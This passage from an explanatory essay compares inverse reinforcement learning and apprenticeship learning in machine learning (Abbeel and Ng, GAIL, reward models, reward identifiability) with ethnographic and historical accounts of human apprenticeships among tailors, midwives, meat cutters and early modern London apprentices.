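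Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using routes recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described the roads with 22 features, such as road type, speed and the number of hard left turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations. On average, 78.8% of the predicted distance matched the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This moderate gain shows that the learned weights captured something about the drivers' choices, but it does not establish that drivers weigh roads this way.

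The second successor drops the short list of features. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) ask why an algorithm should learn a cost function if the aim is to act like the expert. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that produces each state-action pair about as often as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's method is the special case in which the cost must be a weighted sum of chosen features.

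Ho and Ermon's algorithm alternately trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator estimates whether a given state and action came from the learner or the expert, and the policy gets a lower cost for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. This makes Christiano's classifier explicit, and it still counts as apprenticeship learning in the narrow sense because the discriminator acts as a temporary cost function. If the learner ever matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator's best estimate is 50% everywhere. The cost is then the same for every action, so it carries no information about what the expert was trying to achieve.

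On most of nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method did better than both feature matching and behavioural cloning, in which small errors can compound. It equalled the expert at making a humanoid figure move, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged "ant", feature matching did worse than choosing actions at random, which suggests that a fixed list of features can fail badly. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with an arm. The experts in all nine tasks were policies trained on a known cost function, so these results concern copying another program. The method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the experts had.

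### What developers use now

Language models are now a major use of these ideas, but the most common ways to train them are not apprenticeship learning in the narrow sense. As Sun and van der Schaar explain, a model's initial training on a large body of text is behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the model learns to predict what the writer wrote next. Fine-tuning on example answers works the same way.

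Developers then often train a reward model from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between them predicts the person's choice. In the usual formula, if one answer scores two points higher, there is an 88% chance that the person prefers it. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, uses the comparisons to adjust the language model without a separate reward model.

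Sun and van der Schaar class both methods as inverse reinforcement learning. However, the data here are judgements of answers that someone or something else wrote, whereas Abbeel and Ng used recordings of an expert at work. Judgements are more practical for developers to collect, because choosing the better of two answers is easier and cheaper than writing an ideal one. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement at this stage with a rule that checks whether the answer is right and supplies the reward.

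Researchers have meanwhile returned to Ho and Ermon's two-network design for problems where answers are hard to check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a language model that learns to reason from expert answers alone. A critic learns to distinguish those answers from the model's, while the model learns to write answers that the critic classifies as the expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a classifier in a similar way, but when the model's reasoning reaches the same final answer as the expert's, the algorithm adds that reasoning to the classifier's good examples. The classifier therefore no longer treats everything the model does as a mistake, and the model can earn reward for solving a problem in its own way.

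## What happens in a human apprenticeship?

In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger base their account of apprenticeship on five groups of learners: midwives in Yucatán, Mexico; tailors in Liberia; quartermasters in the US Navy; supermarket meat cutters; and members of Alcoholics Anonymous. Lave did the fieldwork on the tailors, and other researchers studied the rest. Lave and Wenger use the meat cutters as their example of an apprenticeship that got in the way of learning.

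Some human apprentices worked under close supervision, but others had almost none.

### The tailors of Monrovia

Between 1973 and 1978, Lave studied the 250 masters and apprentices of Tailors' Alley, who worked in wooden shops with dirt floors and tin roofs, several masters to a shop. An apprenticeship lasted about five years on average. Lave notes that no master could afford to take on two beginners at once, so a master's apprentices were at different stages. A beginner could watch apprentices only slightly ahead, as well as the masters.

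Apprentices first learned to sew by hand, use a treadle sewing machine and press clothes. They then worked through the garments in a rough order, starting with hats and drawers for children and ending with a formal suit called the Higher Heights. Drawers are easy to make because they have straight lines, few pieces and no pockets or waistband. The order also ran from informal clothes to socially important ones, so apprentices learned which clothes people wore on which occasions while learning to make them.

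Apprentices learned the steps for each garment in reverse. A tailor making trousers cuts the cloth, sews the pieces together, and then adds the buttons and hems the cuffs. An apprentice learned the finishing first, then the sewing, and the cutting last. According to Lave, finishing a garment draws attention to its overall shape. Sewing it then shows how the pieces fit together, which explains why the master cut them that way.

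The reverse order also made serious failures less likely. An apprentice can unpick a crooked hem, but trousers cut too narrow waste the cloth.

Lave divides the learning of each step into two phases. In the "way in", the apprentice watched and attempted a first approximation. In the practice phase, the apprentice repeated the whole step from beginning to end, even when parts of it were already easy.

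A beginner learning to make trousers should start with finishing. A film of a master at work would not reveal this, because the master cuts first, then sews, then finishes. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no such teaching order, since in every round it compares a complete policy with the expert's complete recordings.

At least 85% of those who started as apprentices finished and went on working as tailors. Masters ran their own businesses and supervised apprentices in turn. The completion rate doesn't show how well the former apprentices sewed or whether more instruction would have helped them finish sooner.

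### Midwives, quartermasters and Alcoholics Anonymous

A Yucatec midwife usually has a mother or grandmother who is also a midwife. As a girl she may sit quietly in a corner during a prenatal massage, hear stories of difficult births, and run errands. The anthropologist Brigitte Jordan, who studied these families, found that nobody calls her an apprentice at this stage. After having a child of her own, she may go along to a birth and support the woman in labour, as other women once supported her. If she later decides to become a midwife, she pays closer attention but rarely asks questions. She takes over the routine and tedious work first and ends with the birth of the placenta, the part with the greatest cultural significance in Yucatán.

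The older midwife seldom gives lessons, but she does judge the younger one's work. In Jordan's example, a busy mentor decides that Rosa can go in her place because "Rosa already knows how to do a massage". Sending Rosa shows that the mentor considers her skilled enough, and it probably also raises Rosa's standing with the clients.

Quartermasters plot a ship's position. On the ship Edwin Hutchins studied, this took a team of six when the ship entered harbour. Novices began by measuring the depth of the water or taking bearings through a telescope, and they mastered each job before moving to the next. The jobs they learned followed the path of the measurements, from the instruments to the chart. Whoever plotted the position had therefore already done the jobs that produced the measurements, which helped the team find and correct errors.

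Correction was much more direct here than among the midwives. On the open sea one person can do the whole job, and after several months a novice could stand watch with an experienced sailor, who monitored the work and took over if necessary. Novices also had workbooks and exercises, and some had attended a specialised school. Two of the chiefs preferred recruits who hadn't, because those recruits had no bad habits to break. Learning the basics took about a year, and novices had to work alongside experienced colleagues to advance in rank.

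In Alcoholics Anonymous, a newcomer's first contribution may be to pick up a white chip at the end of a meeting, to show that they intend not to drink for the next 24 hours. Newcomers listen to experienced members tell their stories of drinking and recovery. A story may last an hour and have taken years to prepare. Carole Cain, who studied these stories, found that nobody tells newcomers how to construct one. They learn by listening and by talking about their own lives in smaller discussion meetings.

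Members don't usually correct a newcomer openly unless the newcomer's interpretation conflicts with AA beliefs. Instead, later speakers pick up the parts of the newcomer's story that fit, perhaps adding a similar episode with a different interpretation, and ignore the rest. This still corrects the newcomer, by showing them what to say instead. Eventually the member visits someone who is still drinking and tells them the story. Members make these visits when they feel they belong, and others then recognise them as old-timers.

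### The meat cutters

The meat cutters had more formal teaching than the tailors or the midwives. Their union had started a programme that combined trade school with work in a supermarket. A certificate from the school counted as six months of the apprenticeship, and apprentices who earned one received the pay and status of a journeyman, or qualified worker, after two and a half years on the job.

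Hannah Meara Marshall, who studied the programme, found that much of the teaching was out of date. Students learned to make wholesale cuts that the stores didn't use. They also learned to sharpen knives, although a company regularly replaced the stores' dull knives with sharp ones.

At work, managers put apprentices wherever they were most profitable, usually at the automatic wrapping machine. An apprentice who wrapped meat well stayed there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. In some stores, apprentices couldn't even see the meat being cut from where the machine stood. One apprentice, told to return some badly arranged trays, was "scared to go in the back room" among people who knew so much more.

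Lave concludes in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* that these apprentices were legitimate participants in the trade but had no access to meat cutting as peripheral participants. They had jobs and a recognised route to qualification, but they could not get near the work they were meant to learn. By contrast, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has a detailed record of the expert's work but no place in the trade.

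We can't tell from this case whether seeing the work or doing it mattered more, because many of the apprentices had no chance to do either. Apprentices in poor neighbourhoods got to cut meat more often than those in wealthy ones, partly because their mistakes cost the store less. In high-volume stores even the journeymen seldom learned the full trade, because they too specialised in short, repetitive tasks.

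### How much teaching does mastery need?

Lave and Wenger use legitimate peripheral participation to explain both the successes and the failure. New Learning Online quotes their warning that the idea is a way of understanding learning, not "a pedagogical strategy or a teaching technique". A researcher who adopts it first asks what work newcomers may do, what they can see, and whether the practitioners accept them. Who teaches them is a separate question, since Lave and Wenger distinguish learning from intentional instruction.

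In Lave's view, masters usually have little direct effect as teachers, but they are often crucial in giving newcomers a way into the trade. Apprentices see the whole practice early, which helps them learn because they know what they are working towards. They also gain skill as part of becoming practitioners, which gives them a reason to learn. Their progress is visible in their work, so apprenticeship usually involves no outside tests and "little praise or blame".

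The sociologist Howard Becker argued that apprentices suffer because teaching is scarce and they have to seek it out themselves. Lave disagrees, arguing that everyday work and the company of other learners already give learning enough structure.

Other researchers have found more teaching in the tailors' shops. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1987) drew on an unpublished manuscript of Lave's to describe how apprentices learn by observation, coaching and practice. They write that the master gives reminders and help, then gradually withdraws. They attribute the word "coaching" to Lave.

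The disagreement may be partly about what counts as teaching. A master who reaches over to straighten a seam is coaching by Collins and colleagues' definition, but Lave might not call this instruction. The order of tasks is also a borderline case, because it helped beginners learn whether a master planned it for that purpose or the shop had always worked that way.

The five cases support only the claim that people can master a practice with few or no lessons. They don't show that people can do so without any response to their attempts, because most of these newcomers got some response, even if only another speaker's story or an errand that required more skill. Teaching might still have helped, and experiments that compare it with watching are a better test of that.

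Many human apprentices get little explicit correction, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does change its policy after comparing it with the expert's behaviour, so the difference is not simply that the human is corrected and the machine is not. But the algorithm can detect a mistake only if the mistake affects one of the features its designer chose, whereas an experienced midwife may notice a fault in a massage that nobody had thought to list.

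### Masters who hold back

Lave points out a conflict of interest within every community of practice. Old-timers need newcomers to carry on the practice, but those newcomers will eventually replace them. Masters may also withhold knowledge for a more immediate reason, to keep apprentices from leaving. *Between apprenticeship and skill* (Wallis, 2018) describes the case of Thomas Hiat, who was learning distilling, chemistry and surgery in early modern England. Hiat complained that his master kept him out of the room during important distillations. The master replied that the final year was soon enough to learn secrets, and that teaching them earlier would only encourage an apprentice to run away.

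Wallis also examined seventeenth-century disputes from the Lord Mayor's Court of London. Witnesses spoke of "instruction", but much of what they described was exposure to the trade. A druggist had let his apprentice consult the firm's account books, and a merchant had sent his to country fairs. A witness for a wine cooper argued that any lack of instruction was the apprentice's own fault, because a journeyman or a skilled older apprentice was always at home. Wallis concludes that apprenticeship was "more of a chance to learn, rather than to be taught". The London evidence is closer to Becker's view than to Lave's on who has to take the initiative.

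Masters were defending themselves in court, so testimony about how they behaved is not neutral. Martha Drury testified that her son had spent extra time and labour teaching his first apprentice, and that the apprentice often said he was as able as others who had been in the trade three times as long. Because she was speaking for her son, her testimony is weak evidence that the teaching worked, but it suggests that Londoners thought teaching could speed up an apprenticeship.

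Masters had an economic reason to teach little. Wallis finds in *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* that many seventeenth-century London apprentices did not complete their terms, so a master who invested heavily in training might lose the apprentice before the investment paid off. To recover their costs quickly, masters gave apprentices profitable work even when it was unskilled. Apprentices sometimes objected. One accused an apothecary of making him pound ingredients in a mortar, a job that journeymen and other servants often did.

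Lave writes that apprenticeship in Europe and America has a "deservedly ugly reputation" as a means of exploiting children and other newcomers, in some periods as virtual slaves. Esther Goody's history of West African apprenticeship, which Lave and Wenger summarise, includes earlier arrangements in which families exchanged children's labour through fostering, pawning and slavery. In later apprenticeships, learners exchanged their labour for a chance to learn. Lave takes the West African and Yucatec cases as evidence that apprenticeship need not be exploitative, but adds that exploitation, where it occurs, shapes what people learn. The meat cutters are a mild example, since the store's profits determined which tasks they practised.

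*First You Must Master Pain* (Lancy, 2012) surveys research on children learning crafts such as pottery and weaving. Lancy argues that apprenticeship trains novices in a skill and also prepares them to join a social and cultural elite of master craftsmen, which might explain why they put up with hard conditions. Lancy also distinguishes apprenticeship from informal ways of passing on skills, so the Yucatec midwives might not count as apprentices.

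When a master is unhelpful, some apprentices learn in secret. In *The Body Impolitic*, Herzfeld describes workshops in small Cretan towns where apprentices face so much obstruction that they have to learn "by stealth and guile". David Sutton (2006), in a review of the book, notes that they pretend to be bored and indifferent so they can better "steal" the technique. Herzfeld (2024) compares Greek and Thai apprenticeships in *A Knowing Look* and writes that apprentices often learn by direct observation against their masters' wishes, though cultural differences may affect how and what they learn.

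Apprentices can also learn by stealth from someone who is eager to teach. *Stolen Knowledge* (Brown and Duguid, 1996) quotes the Indian writer Rabindranath Tagore's recollection of a great musician who stayed in the family house and was determined to give him music lessons. Tagore learned nothing from the lessons but casually picked up "a certain amount of stolen knowledge".

Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the expert is simply trying to do the task well. A master who hides the crucial step is also trying to keep others from seeing it, and their algorithm could mistake the concealment for part of the craft. An apprentice who knows that the master is hiding the step can look for a place to stand where it is easier to see.

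### Picking up unstated rules

Even a willing master cannot explain everything. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, argues that apprentices unconsciously pick up the rules of an art by watching and emulating the master, including rules "which are not explicitly known to the master himself". Since neither person can state these rules, the apprentice cannot examine them first and has to trust the master's way of working. For Polanyi, learning by example therefore means submitting to authority, and a society that wants to preserve this kind of knowledge must submit to tradition.

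Apprenticeship learning in machine learning also starts from an expert who can do something but cannot write down how. But Polanyi's apprentice makes attempts in the master's presence, while Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works from a finished recording. The apprentice also absorbs the rules themselves, whereas the algorithm only has to match the expert's performance.

An apprentice who imitates uncritically may pick up a master's bad habits along with the hidden rules, because the apprentice cannot tell them apart. Watching several masters reduces this risk. Collins and colleagues point out that it shows apprentices there is more than one way to do a task, and that no single person has all the expertise.

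An apprentice in the Cretan workshops who steals a technique trusts the master's skill but defies the master's wishes. This also complicates Polanyi's idea of submission, because an apprentice can accept a master's way of working without obeying the master in everything else.

### Cognitive apprenticeship

Collins, Brown and Newman wanted to use apprenticeship methods to teach reading, writing and mathematics in schools. Their main difficulty was that thinking is hard to observe. A pupil cannot watch a teacher understand a paragraph the way an apprentice can watch a tailor sew a seam. In cognitive apprenticeship, teachers and pupils therefore make their thinking visible to each other. A teacher might read a passage aloud in one voice and describe her thoughts about it in another.

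Cognitive apprenticeship also changes how learners get their tasks. In a workshop, the tasks depend on what customers want, which Collins and colleagues criticize as "one of the great inefficiencies of traditional apprenticeship". In cognitive apprenticeship, the teacher chooses tasks for what pupils can learn from them, and varies them so that pupils find out where else a skill applies.

One example is reciprocal teaching, in which a teacher and pupils take turns leading a discussion of a text. The leader asks a question about a paragraph, summarises it, and may predict what comes next. According to *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, poor readers in a pilot study improved their comprehension scores from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. Six months later they still scored 60%. The lessons combined several methods, so the scores don't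 show how much each one contributed.

Cognitive apprenticeship has six methods, and only some of them have a counterpart in Abbeel and Ng's procedure.

| Method | What happens in cognitive apprenticeship | Abbeel and Ng's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The teacher performs the task and makes the thinking behind it visible. | Partly present. The expert performs the task, but the recording contains no explanation. |
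| Coaching | The teacher watches the learner's attempts and offers hints, feedback and new tasks. | Absent. The expert does not respond to the learner's policies during the search. |
| Scaffolding | The teacher does the parts the learner cannot yet manage, then gradually withdraws this support. | No close counterpart. The designer supplies the features, but does not withdraw them as the policy improves. |
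| Articulation | The learner puts knowledge and reasoning into words. | Absent. The algorithm produces reward weights, but these need not explain the expert's behaviour or the learner's. |
| Reflection | The learner compares their own way of solving a problem with an expert's or another learner's. | Partly present. The algorithm compares feature expectations, which measure results and not reasoning. |
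| Exploration | The learner chooses problems and tries to solve them independently. | Mostly absent. The program searches for a good policy, but the task is fixed. |

The algorithm comes closest to modelling and reflection, and it has nothing like coaching. However, Collins and colleagues designed the six methods for classrooms, and many human apprentices would not get all of them either. A midwife's apprentice who rarely asks questions does little articulation, at least with her mentor, and an apprentice stuck at a wrapping machine has few chances to explore. So a blank in the third column marks a difference from good teaching, but not always from apprenticeship as people have practised it.

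### An apprentice model of human evolution

In *The Evolved Apprentice*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny uses apprenticeship to explain how humans came to differ from other great apes. He argues that our ancestors gradually enriched the environment in which the next generation learned. They shared information and cooperated in other parts of life, including reproduction, and these changes reinforced one another. A tailor's shop is a modern example of such an environment, since it gives a beginner tools, manageable tasks and skilled people to watch.

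John Sutton, in *Skill and Collaboration in the Evolution of Human Cognition*, calls Sterelny's theory an "apprentice learning model". The phrase is very close to the machine-learning term, but the theory is about human evolution, not inferring rewards. Sterelny, in *The Evolved Apprentice Model*, responds to a suggestion that the model might also apply to present-day questions about how people gain knowledge from one another. He wonders whether it would then become too general to explain much.

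## What can be learned from watching alone?

Apprentices in the Monrovia tailors' shops and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm both learn partly by watching, but behaviour alone never establishes what someone is trying to achieve. Suppose a recorded driver's reward is zero in every state. Every way of driving then earns the same total, so every way is optimal, including the recorded one. A reward function of all zeros therefore fits any recording, but it doesn't show what the driver wants.

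In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the wider problem that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. They suggest choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse policies. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb, not evidence about the driver. It could make a slight preference for the right-hand lane look like a strong one.

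A reward function is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could single it out. Identifiability is separate from Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of trajectories. More recordings would give a better estimate of the driver's policy, but they would not help distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same policy.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change how policies rank. Reward shaping also keeps the same best policy, but it can make the rewards very different from the originals.

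A driver leaving work can go straight home, for a reward of 5, or stop at a shop first. Stopping earns nothing and delays the 5 by one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, going via the shop is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the driver goes straight home. If the reward for reaching the shop rises by 9 and the reward for leaving it falls by 10, going via the shop is worth 9 + 0.9 × (5 − 10), which is still 4.5.

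The new reward function seems to describe someone who loves arriving at shops and hates leaving them, but this person drives home exactly as before. The general recipe is to choose any function *h* that gives each state a number, and then set

new reward = old reward + γ × h(next state) − h(current state)

In the example, *h* is 10 at the shop and 0 everywhere else.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem in machine learning and in economics, where researchers also infer preferences from sequences of choices. It gives an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the usual model of noisy choice, this reward function reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly and differs from the true one only by shaping. Anyone can construct such a function for any behaviour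 by assuming that people want to do whatever they do, so a perfect fit is not evidence that an inferred reward function is the true one.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't depend on finding the true reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a method for finding out what someone wants does need to find the true reward.

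The true reward also matters if circumstances change, because shaping cancels out only while actions keep the same effects. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An ant trained by Ho and Ermon's method failed completely. Fu and colleagues' own method learns the shaping separately so that it can be discarded, and the ant learned to crawl using the reward that remained. They can prove that this method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, only if actions have predictable effects and the reward depends on the state alone.

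### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

So far the observer has known that the driver picks the best policy, or nearly the best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's mistakes and biases. The observer has to work out both the planner and the reward function from the behaviour alone.

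In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, and she must either call or fold. She calls, and at least three combinations of planner and reward function fit that choice.

| Alice's planner | Alice's reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action that best serves her reward | Winning money is good (R) | She calls |
| Chooses the action that worst serves her reward | Winning money is bad (−R) | She calls |
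| Always calls in this situation, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She calls |

An observer could construct the same three combinations for everything Alice ever does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an Alice with the reversed reward who is more believable than a person who always does the opposite of what she wants. This Alice is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win. He has been playing confidently, so she thinks he has the one hand that beats hers, and she calls because she expects to lose.

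Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching Alice in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards, would solve the problem in practice, but only because observers already assume a great deal about how people think. They prove that even if an observer knew what Alice would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still fit her behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever a program then does on Alice's behalf, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

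Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Turning the rational Alice into the reversed one takes only two added minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length. The Alice with fixed habits is about as simple as possible, because her program contains only a description of her behaviour and a reward function set to zero. Any explanation has to reproduce all of that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the description.

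A realistic explanation is probably longer. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Alice would have to include the size of every such bias. The claim about length is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its reversed twin.

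### What would narrow it down?

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. They call them "normative assumptions". Their result therefore does not rule out a machine inferring what people want, provided somebody builds in such assumptions.

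Even a small assumption can greatly increase what researchers can infer from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading fiction in instalments, who could stop after any episode. The researchers set the reward for stopping at zero, which let them separate the value of reading the next episode from the value of what might follow. In a study of professional tennis, other researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred what the servers believed about their chances with different serves. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither came from the data. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

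Researchers can also observe the same person in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that this can identify the reward if the person's choices are random in a known way and the observer sees the person act under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the shop example, the added 9 and the subtracted 10 cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, going via the shop is worth 4 under the original reward function and 5 under the shaped one, so the two drivers would stop at the shop at different rates. This separates the original reward from the shaped one, but it doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because the proof assumes the planner is known.

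Randomness in a demonstrator's behaviour is useful. In models like Ziebart and colleagues', the share of trips on each route shows how much better one route is than another, whereas a driver who always takes the best route reveals only that it is the best. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that with a correct model of a noisy demonstrator, the inferred reward function ranks every policy in that environment in the same order as the true one, which isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal.

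For many purposes a partial answer is enough. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Several reward functions might explain why drivers avoid a certain hill, but if they all give the same best route around it, the recommendation is the same whichever one is used. Economists have shown that some predictions about new circumstances are also the same under every reward function that fits the data, although many others are not.

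### How much do wrong assumptions matter?

Every method assumes something about how people act, and the common assumptions are too simple. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman note that people have false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time. People also repeat their mistakes, so treating mistakes as random noise doesn't solve the problem. For example, a driver who underestimates the evening traffic every day will seem to like being stuck in it.

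Skalse and Abate calculated how far off the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward with an error of that size may be no better than one picked at random.

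| What the program gets wrong | Size of the mistake | Largest possible error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are | Any | 0 |
| How steeply the person discounts the future | Any, however small | At least 0.5 |
| What effects actions have | Any, however small | At least 0.5 |
| How often the person takes each action | Any, however small | Close to 1 |

The discounting result is worrying because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Two drivers in the shop example, both with a true discount factor of 0.9, show how a tiny mistake can matter so much. One driver's reward function is shaped with *h* equal to 1,000 at the shop, and the other's with *h* equal to −1,000. Both drivers still go straight home.

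If a program assumes a discount factor of 0.89, going via the shop is worth 14.45 under one driver's reward function and −5.55 under the other's, compared with 5 for going straight home. The two reward functions now favour different routes, but the drivers behave identically, so the program has to infer the same reward function for both and will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

A mistake about the effects of actions causes similar trouble. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a step to the right on a slippery floor is equally likely to go straight or to slide diagonally to either side. One person gets a reward of 1 for all three outcomes. Another gets −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both people step to the right equally often, so a program that wrongly assumes the floor is dry cannot distinguish them, even though the second person would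 avoid that step on a dry floor.

The last row of the table applies even if the program has the right model, because it usually has only a sample of the person's behaviour. If someone is almost indifferent between two options, a small error in the measured frequencies can reverse the apparent preference. Skalse and Abate show that requiring the rewards to have a minimum overall size doesn't restore the guarantee.

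These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions can break a guarantee, even if the program would do well with most people. Few drivers would value arriving at a shop at 900 and leaving it at −995. A designer could exclude such reward functions in advance, but would have to be sure of not excluding the true one. Experimental results are less bleak. Skalse and Abate cite tests by Chan and colleagues (2021), who used a range of models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

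A program can learn a model of the person instead of assuming one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this for behaviour that may be suboptimal in any way. But supervised learning needs examples with known answers, so somebody has to find out by other means what some of the demonstrators want before the program can infer it for the rest.

### How people infer one another's aims

Human observers face the same mathematical limits, but they readily attribute aims. *Social cognition*, a textbook chapter, describes Heider and Simmel's 1944 animation of simple shapes moving around. Most viewers see the shapes as characters with goals and emotions.

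In one theory of how people do this, which is close to inverse reinforcement learning, the observer uses a rough model of how people make decisions to work backwards from a decision to the preference behind it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, considered existing data too coarse to test this theory thoroughly. In a later experiment, reported in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), they showed participants 47 choices and asked them to rank how strongly each one suggested a preference for a particular item. For instance, someone who gives up three other sweets for a chocolate bar presumably likes chocolate more than someone who gives up one. The participants' inferences agreed with the predictions of the inverse decision-making model.

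This is good evidence that people reason roughly as the theory describes. But the researchers compared the model with the participants' judgements, not with what the choosers wanted, so they did not test whether those judgements were right.

Outside the laboratory, people also start with a lot of relevant knowledge. An apprentice in Monrovia who sees the master carry a stool to the doorway late in the afternoon can guess at once that the master wants better light, because the apprentice's own eyes tire in poor light. They both need to earn a living, so the apprentice can easily understand why the master finishes a cheap pair of trousers before buying the next day's cloth. Their shared culture helps the apprentice understand why a formal suit gets more care than a child's drawers.

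The designer of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would have to supply much of this as features, such as the light on the cloth and the money left for tomorrow. If the designer leaves out the light, the algorithm can only attribute the move to the doorway to another feature. The algorithm also needs a model of how people act, whereas the apprentice already has some idea of the mistakes a tired tailor makes. ODYSSEUS had the same difficulty when it lacked the medical rule that would justify a physician's question.

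A list of features may still not be enough, because people don't attend to all of them equally. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the robot a set of candidate features and models how much care the person takes over each one. A person's behaviour varies more on the features they neglect, so demonstrations provide less information about those features. If a driver drifts between lanes while arguing with a passenger, a human observer can see the argument and ignore the drifting. A program with only the car's position might conclude that the driver doesn't mind which lane they're in.

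Shared background has limits too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. An apprentice from outside a community may therefore misread its members' aims, and may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which habits are norms.

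### Inferring rewards with language models

Researchers can use language models to test reward inference against a known answer. They train a model on a reward function they have chosen, try to recover that function from the model's output, and compare the two. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to write less toxic text.

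The researchers gave the inference method pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a non-toxic one from the trained model and a toxic one from the model before that training. The method searched for a reward function that scored the non-toxic output higher. The recovered reward functions classified text as toxic or non-toxic with about 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward function. When the researchers used them to train new models, the results on toxicity tests were comparable or better.

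The method therefore recovered a useful reward function but not an exact copy, which would have had the same accuracy as the original. In a simpler test with 500 short sentences, the recovered reward function found over 90% of the target sentences. Its ordering of the sentences matched the original's much less closely, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers had also sorted the examples by toxicity beforehand, but someone examining a model with an unknown aim would not know what to sort by.

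When nobody knows the true reward, researchers need another way to test an inferred one. Wiliński and colleagues compared answers to test whether their inferred reward was useful for training, but many different reward functions could be useful for that.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, in which a model learns to predict an expert's next word, is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model therefore implicitly contains a reward for each word or fragment. To extract these rewards, the researchers use reward shaping and measure each reward against a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline matters because, as in Rawat and Rust's extreme case, a model's probabilities fit many reward functions equally well.

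Researchers could also check learned rewards against human judgement. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that psychologists' models of how people infer goals could serve as a benchmark. A reward function that passed would match what people infer from the same behaviour, although those inferences could also be wrong.

A person can also inspect the reward function directly, if it is readable. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and improve them by repeated selection against expert trajectories. They tested the method on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and tasks on Android phones, and policies trained on these rewards were strong compared with imitation learning and with training on the true reward. Readable code doesn't make the true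 reward identifiable, but it lets a person reject a reward function that fits the recordings and makes no sense to a human, such as one that gives a driver a reward of 900 for arriving at a shop and a penalty of 995 for leaving.

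## What does an expert who means to teach add?

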